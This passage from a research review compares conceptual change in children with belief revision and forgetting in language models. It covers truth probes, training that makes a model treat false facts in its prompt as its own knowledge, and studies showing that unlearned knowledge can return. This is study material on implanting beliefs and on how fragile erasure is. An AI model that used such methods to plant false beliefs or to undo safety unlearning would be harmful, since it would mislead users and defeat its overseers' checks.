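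This is good evidence that activations follow changes in a text in an orderly way. But a story that turns sad doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, and the ratings describe the story rather than the world. The account also treats the space itself as fixed. A prompt that imposes a new order on the days of the week seems to move the regions of that space, while a sad turn in a story only moves the model from one region to another. If the chakras conversation worked like the story, it changed the model's position among its concepts without moving the concepts themselves.

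### False facts in the prompt

A model may go along with a false statement while still representing it as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs of this in Qwen3 8B. They put one false fact at a time in a marked field of the prompt, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then asked questions that depended on that fact, such as how high Canada's capital is above sea level.

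The ordinary model sometimes used the false fact, but when it did, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would make more likely in the output. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. In the ordinary model, these words came up far more often when the prompt contained a false fact.

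They then trained the model to treat whatever was in the marked field as its own knowledge, using documents about thousands of false facts. Each document assumed that one fact was true and came after a field containing that fact. On simple questions about false facts it had not trained on, the model used the false fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. After training, words for falsity came up about as rarely with a false fact in the field as with a true one.

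So the same sentence in a prompt can have different effects inside a model, depending on its training. The trained model's beliefs were still shallower than those of models fine-tuned on a single false fact, giving way more often when a user pushed back. Part of the drop in words for falsity in the lens result may also come from a general loss of scepticism, because the trained models produced fewer of these words than the original even when a false statement appeared outside the marked field.

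The ordinary model's result conflicts with an earlier finding by Slocum and colleagues, whose truth probe usually classified a false fact as true when it came only from a prompt. They used a different model, so both findings could be right. It could also be that the probe detects what the model is treating as true for now, while the lens picks up the model's objections to it.

### What the reversals could mean

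The reversals after the chakras conversation may have occurred because the model changed its belief about chakras, because it took on the role of someone who believes in them, or because the probe stopped measuring factuality.

There is some evidence that the probe failed. The first version certainly failed on opposite day, and training the second on opposite-day questions protected it against only one way the expected answer can differ from the true one. After a long conversation, another method for finding a truth direction, which uses no labelled answers, often did worse than chance even on general facts.

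Lampinen and colleagues also found a direction just before the answer that made the model more likely to say "yes" when they added it to the activations. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely. A direction that has opposite effects at two points in a conversation can't have one fixed meaning. (In the consciousness conversation, its effect didn't reverse.)

But the second probe still worked on general facts, so it had not failed completely. More importantly, a faulty probe can't explain why the model answered every question about chakras wrongly. One of the other two explanations has to account for those answers, even if the probe failed.

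Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role. They had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, and after a few turns the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In another test, the user ended the chakras conversation by saying it had been an evaluation and asking for a review. After the model criticised its earlier answers in its next turn, the margin moved much of the way back. The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, since a narrator doesn't have to believe the story. The fall from 90% to 63% on questions about what kind of system the model is fits too, because a model playing a god should answer those questions differently.

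The argument about consciousness is less decisive than it looks, because each side gave reasons for its view, and a very credulous listener who was persuaded by whoever spoke last would also swing back and forth. The main evidence for a change of belief is that the answers and the activations moved together, and that the margin stayed below zero even after the model had criticised itself. But the margin could also have stayed below zero because the model was playing a role and was slow to drop it.

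We can't use the AGM rules to tell whether a model holds a belief or is playing a role. In *Supposing versus learning*, Bonanno distinguishes learning that something is true from supposing it to work out what would follow. He argues that AGM can be read as a theory of supposing. If so, a model could follow every postulate while only playing a role.

A better test would separate who makes a claim from how good the evidence for it is. In one conversation, the user could present detailed evidence for chakras while the model's turns remain sceptical. In another, the model's turns could assert that chakras are real without giving any reasons. If the model's later answers follow the evidence, it is probably revising a belief, and if they follow its own earlier turns, it is probably playing a role. Researchers could then give the model a practical task that depends on the claim but doesn't call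 for the role, as they do to measure belief depth after fine-tuning.

Researchers could test the probe by training a new one on many conversations in which the expected answer and the true answer differ, then applying it to a conversation on a new topic. If the new probe still separated true answers from false ones, the model would have kept information about truth that the old probe missed. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the information could be there in a form the new probe can't detect. Applying the Jacobian lens to the chakras conversation would be a separate check, since a model playing a part might still produce words meaning "false" internally.

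None of the three explanations involves a new concept, but a fourth possibility in the consciousness conversation does involve a change of meaning. If "experience" gradually came to cover any processing of information during the discussion, a model could answer "yes" to a question it had earlier answered "no" without changing its mind. Ingold gave a similar explanation of Darcy's answers about the earth. The margin can't detect this change because it is calculated as if the question meant the same thing throughout. Researchers could check for it by asking the model, before and after the conversation, whether a thermostat or a pocket calculator has experiences.

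## Whether the old concept survives

A child who learns that plants are alive may lose her earlier idea that living things are things that move by themselves, or she may keep it alongside the new one. Researchers traditionally assumed that the new idea replaces the old one. *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* compares this kind of change to remodelling a house, which erases the original layout. If the assumption is right, the old idea shouldn't affect how she answers questions about plants as an adult.

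### Slow answers to scientific statements

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements from ten areas of science and mathematics as true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. A child's theory and the scientific theory gave the same answer for half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and opposite answers for the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The two halves had similar wording and length, and each contained as many true statements as false ones.

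Students were less accurate and slower on the conflicting statements in all ten areas, although the difference in speed was statistically significant in only eight. The table gives the results for six of the areas.

| Area | A conflicting statement | Correct when theories agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | Coral is alive | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
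| Matter | Air is composed of matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Fractions | 1/13 is greater than 1/30 | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Astronomy | The Earth revolves around the sun | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Evolution | Humans are descended from sea-dwelling creatures | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | A moving bullet loses height | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |

The delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. But on the conflicting statements about evolution and mechanics, students did no better than guessing. Many may never have learned the scientific theory and so had no new concept to compete with the old one. The results for physiology and fractions are better evidence, because most students knew the right answers and still took about half a second longer.

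Shtulman and Valcarcel also expected more conflict in areas where people give up the childhood theory later, such as mechanics. The accuracy gap fits this, at 23 percentage points in the late areas and 19 in the early ones. They also report a longer delay in the late areas (507 milliseconds against 375), but their times for the separate areas average out to a delay of 300 milliseconds in the late areas and 376 in the early ones, so that part of the finding is doubtful.

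In 2012 they published a version with 150 students, which Scientific American described, and concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions without replacing them.

### Scientists in a hurry

Knowing too little science was probably not the only reason the students were slow, since experts can be slow too. Shtulman and Valcarcel describe an experiment by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill in which biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals as living things.

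The psychologist Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues studied explanations that give natural things a purpose, which young children readily accept. According to Bostonia's *the natural design default* (2013), they asked 80 scientists at universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT to judge explanations of natural events, and hurried some of them. The hurried scientists accepted more unwarranted explanations of this kind, such as that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), they call reasoning from purpose a "cognitive default". The British Psychological Society reports that humanities academics also accepted more of these explanations when hurried, but no more than the scientists did, so scientific training seems to have given no special protection.

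Both results have simpler explanations. A hurried reader could take "The earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light" as a true statement of what the ozone layer does. The experts may also have had the wrong expertise. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than other people do.

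Brain imaging is another way to look for a suppressed answer. *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* (Shtulman and Legare, 2020) reviews studies in which people had to tell working electric circuits from plausible ones that wouldn't work. Physics experts showed more activity than novices in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions associated with noticing errors and holding back responses. Shtulman and Young also cite *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* as evidence that scientists judge counterintuitive statements faster than other people do, but still more slowly than they judge intuitive ones.

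The experts may have been holding back a naive answer, but these regions are active in many difficult tasks, so their activity can't show what a person is holding back or that the old answer belongs to a whole theory. *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning* adds that accepting a true statement that seems false may involve different reasoning from rejecting a false one that seems true. Earlier studies generally combined the two, which may be one reason the role of inhibition is still unclear.

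### Whether an old theory causes the delay

People are also slower to agree that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Nobody infers from this that people once had a theory in which penguins weren't birds, because penguins are simply less typical birds. Oaks and moss may likewise be less typical living things than owls.

Shtulman and Legare tested a related possibility, that people hesitate because the words in a statement seldom occur together. Most people accept that cows drink milk, for example, because they associate cows with milk, although cows drink water. They had 134 undergraduates each judge 400 statements about life and matter. To measure association, they counted how often the words appeared in the same published documents. To measure how well each thing fitted the childhood theory, they had students rate whether it moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings or,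 for matter, whether it can be seen, felt and lifted.

The ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% of the variation in speed, while the word counts explained 10% and 5%. For example, all the students correctly said that tables aren't alive, in 0.90 seconds on average. Only 77% said the same of fire, which they had rated as more lifelike, and they took 1.19 seconds.

This makes it unlikely that word association is the main cause, though Shtulman and Legare acknowledge that their measure of it was weak. On average, the two words appeared together in only 2.1% of the documents, which were written by other people rather than the students who gave the ratings. The ratings also can't separate the effect of a childhood theory from that of typicality, because an owl both fits the theory and is a typical living thing.

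Some of the statements are also open to dispute. The researchers took the scientific view to be that flames aren't matter, but a flame is largely hot gas, often with soot, so a well-informed student had good reason to hesitate.

Alternatively, people may hesitate over what a word means. "Weight" in "air has weight" could mean how heavy something feels, or its mass multiplied by gravity. Shtulman and Legare doubt this explanation because scientists and people trained to favour the scientific answer are slow too. But the explanation is largely compatible with the old concept surviving, since someone who has to choose between two meanings must have both.

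An experiment described by Shtulman and Young comes closer to the child's undifferentiated "heavy", which mixes weight with density. Adults judged which of two balls, one wooden and one lead, was more likely to float, and they took longer when the wooden ball was larger. We would expect this delay if adults still had the child's concept, but the ball's size could also have distracted them if they had no such concept.

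### What teaching changes, and what illness does

Shtulman and Young tried to remove the conflict. In one experiment, 100 students judged statements shown between pictures. Scientific pictures, such as force diagrams, made them slightly more accurate than everyday pictures did, but no faster overall.

In another study, 138 students judged statements about life and matter before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics. The tutorial explained the science and corrected the childhood idea. On the topic they studied, the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay on counterintuitive statements fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell as much on the topic they hadn't studied, so practice with the task probably explains the drop. An earlier study with children also found an improvement in accuracy but not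 speed.

These results replicate the original delay with new statements, but all the studies share an author and a method. They also fit the typicality explanation, since a student can learn from seven minutes of teaching that moss is alive, but moss is still not a typical living thing.

People with Alzheimer's disease provide better evidence that the old concept survives. Even with plenty of time, they define life by movement, seldom name plants as living things, and say that the sun, wind and fire are alive. They also accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink, which healthy people of their age don't. Typicality alone wouldn't lead someone to define life by movement. Their answers resemble a preschooler's, so the old theory may have been there all along. But patients could also have formed a similar theory again, since animals move and plants seem not to.

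Shtulman and Young attribute the patients' answers to a loss of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. This ability is part of executive function, the mental abilities people use to control their thinking. But Alzheimer's disease also damages knowledge, so the patients may have lost the scientific concept itself.

*Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence* reports that adolescents answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly but only 55% of those that invited a misconception, which also took them longer (6.7 seconds compared with 5.2). A score of 55% is close to guessing, as were the students' answers on mechanics, so many of the adolescents may not have known the science.

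If executive function matters here, it helps people use a scientific concept they already have. It may also help children acquire the concept, but finding that adults have to hold back an old answer wouldn't show this.

Shtulman and Young conclude that people learn science by adding representations rather than refining a single one. This is compatible with Carey's account of conceptual change, because a person who keeps her old concept of life still had to acquire a new one that includes plants. An old concept may survive because it remains useful. For example, the idea that closer is warmer works well for a campfire, even though it leads people to wrongly explain summer by saying that the earth is closer to the sun.

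### Testing what a network has forgotten

When fine-tuning stops a language model from giving an old answer, the model may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Prompts can raise the same uncertainty without fine-tuning. When a prompt reorders the days of the week, the old order persists in the activations at the word for each day. Psychologists have long distinguished what a person has stored from what she can recall. In 1996, Harvey and Stone reported that neural networks could recover forgotten associations while learning unrelated tasks.

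O'Neill and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge by measuring the probability the model gave to old facts, which they had taught as repeated statements. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact after learning others, but still gave a sentence stating the fact a higher probability than before it was taught. A median of 69% of the original increase remained, measured on a logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of the model's wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later, which suggests that newer facts interfered with recall of the older ones. O'Neill and colleagues call the higher probability indirect evidence, since a model can give a sentence a high probability without being able to retrieve the answer.

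Another test is whether the model relearns a concept quickly. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applied this test to Gemma 2 2B after attempts to erase 18 concepts, fine-tuning the model on paragraphs about each concept that left out the answers to the test questions. The researchers treat any recovery as a sign that the knowledge had only been suppressed. With both erasure methods they examined, recovery levelled off after two passes through the paragraphs.

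However, the model could have worked out some answers for the first time from the paragraphs. To rule this out, researchers would need to give the same paragraphs to a model that had never known the concept. Testing for recovery after unrelated training avoids this problem, and *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge can return after such training. One explanation it considers is that erasure often changes the weights so little that almost any further training can undo it.

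Researchers can also try to restore an old answer by reversing a small part of what fine-tuning changed. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ali Holmov and others, in which blocking under 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits made with ROME and MEMIT. An edited model that no longer outputs Paris as the capital of France may therefore still contain the old fact. Reversing every change would restore the original model, so the test is informative only if the reversal is small or leaves much of the new learning in place.

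### Old facts that disappear and return

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a network can partly recover old facts without being retrained on them. They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as home town, each group had its own set of possible answers. They then trained the network on new people whose answers all came from B's sets. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined.

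The collapse happened because training on the new people moved the activations for all the old facts in roughly the same direction, which favoured answers from B's set. As an invented example, suppose that for someone in group A the network gives Boston a score of 5, Denver 3, and Lisbon, which is in B's set, 2. If the shared shift adds 4 to the score of every answer in B's set, Lisbon rises to 6 and becomes the network's answer. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the network has kept what it had learned about this person. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

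The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the network's activations to a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, rescaling shrinks whatever distinguishes one fact from another. At first this helps the network learn the new facts, because the distinguishing parts point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with the right answers, so training reduces it and the network can recall the old facts again. The lasting loss comes from smaller changes that differ from fact to fact and keep accumulating throughout.

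Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts paired invented people with randomly chosen answers, recall of the old facts again collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products, recall kept declining. A car's name suggests that a carmaker made it, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it.

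For each set of weights, the researchers removed the single direction that accounted for most of the change. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also made the model worse at the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version that was equally good at the new ones. This is strong evidence that much of the old knowledge was hidden, at least in the one pretrained model they tested.

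### Understanding what it no longer produces

A network's knowledge of facts about individuals is weak evidence about its concepts, because it can lose or recover those facts without changing how it groups things. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied groupings directly with an artificial language. A hidden symbol in this language could take, for example, any of six forms, much as one meaning can have six synonyms. The researchers trained transformers on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three forms of each symbol.

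The networks soon almost stopped producing the other three forms. To test whether the networks still understood these forms, the researchers replaced a form in the text with one of the dropped synonyms and compared the activations. For a long time, the replacement barely changed the activations, and the networks still used dropped forms in a text to predict what came next. They began to treat the dropped forms as if they had different meanings only after orders of magnitude more training.

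Luo and colleagues varied the size of each training step, η, to find out why the second change was so slow. After t steps, a weight moves a distance proportional to η × t if every step pushes it in the same direction, but proportional to η × √t if the pushes are random, because they partly cancel. With steps a third as large, the same movement therefore takes three times as many steps under a steady push and nine times as many under random ones. The dropped forms disappeared from the output at the rate expected for a steady push, while the groupings decayed at the rate expected for random drift. When the researchers prevented training from suppressing the dropped forms any further, the groupings decayed just as fast.

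They found a similar sequence in a network trained on English and French, then on English alone. Within 100 steps of the switch, it could no longer write French well, but its ability to tell meaningful French from shuffled French declined only later. If they resumed French training before this second decline, the network recovered its French immediately, but if they waited, it relearned French much less well. In two larger models trained on computer code, the two declines happened separately only in some cases.

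### How far the comparison goes

Adults who hesitate over whether moss is alive and networks that have stopped writing French both seem to keep something that no longer shows in their answers. The evidence is more direct for the networks, because researchers examined the same network before and after fine-tuning and could intervene on what remained. Researchers did not test the Yale professors as preschoolers, so the claim that they still have a childhood theory is based on what other children think.

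The old knowledge that survives also differs in whether it conflicts with the new. A child's theory of life contradicts the adult's, whereas English doesn't contradict French, and facts about new people don't conflict with facts about earlier ones. Luo and colleagues' networks were never given evidence that the dropped forms were wrong, and they eventually lost the groupings through random drift. This changed the relations among concepts but explained nothing new.

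People also keep using their old concepts when they lift shopping bags, watch the sun rise and see animals move, so they get practice with intuitive theories long after school has contradicted them. Once a network is trained only on English, it gets no such practice in French. This could explain why intuitive theories seem to last for decades while the network's French faded with continued training, although people and networks also differ in many other ways.

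Networks also have no counterpart to the delay, because a standard transformer does the same amount of computation for each token, whether or not the question is counterintuitive. These experiments don't show anything like inhibitory control either. In Palit and colleagues' networks, a shift in the activations hid the old facts, and no separate process detected an old answer and held it back.

The closest example of an old theory surviving is the model that Slocum and colleagues taught a false law of gravity, because it could still identify that law as false. But learning that law required no new concepts. A closer comparison with children would need a network that had replaced one concept with two, as the magnetism model did when it separated magnets from iron. Researchers could then test whether a small change to the network's weights brought back the single concept and all its mistaken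 predictions.
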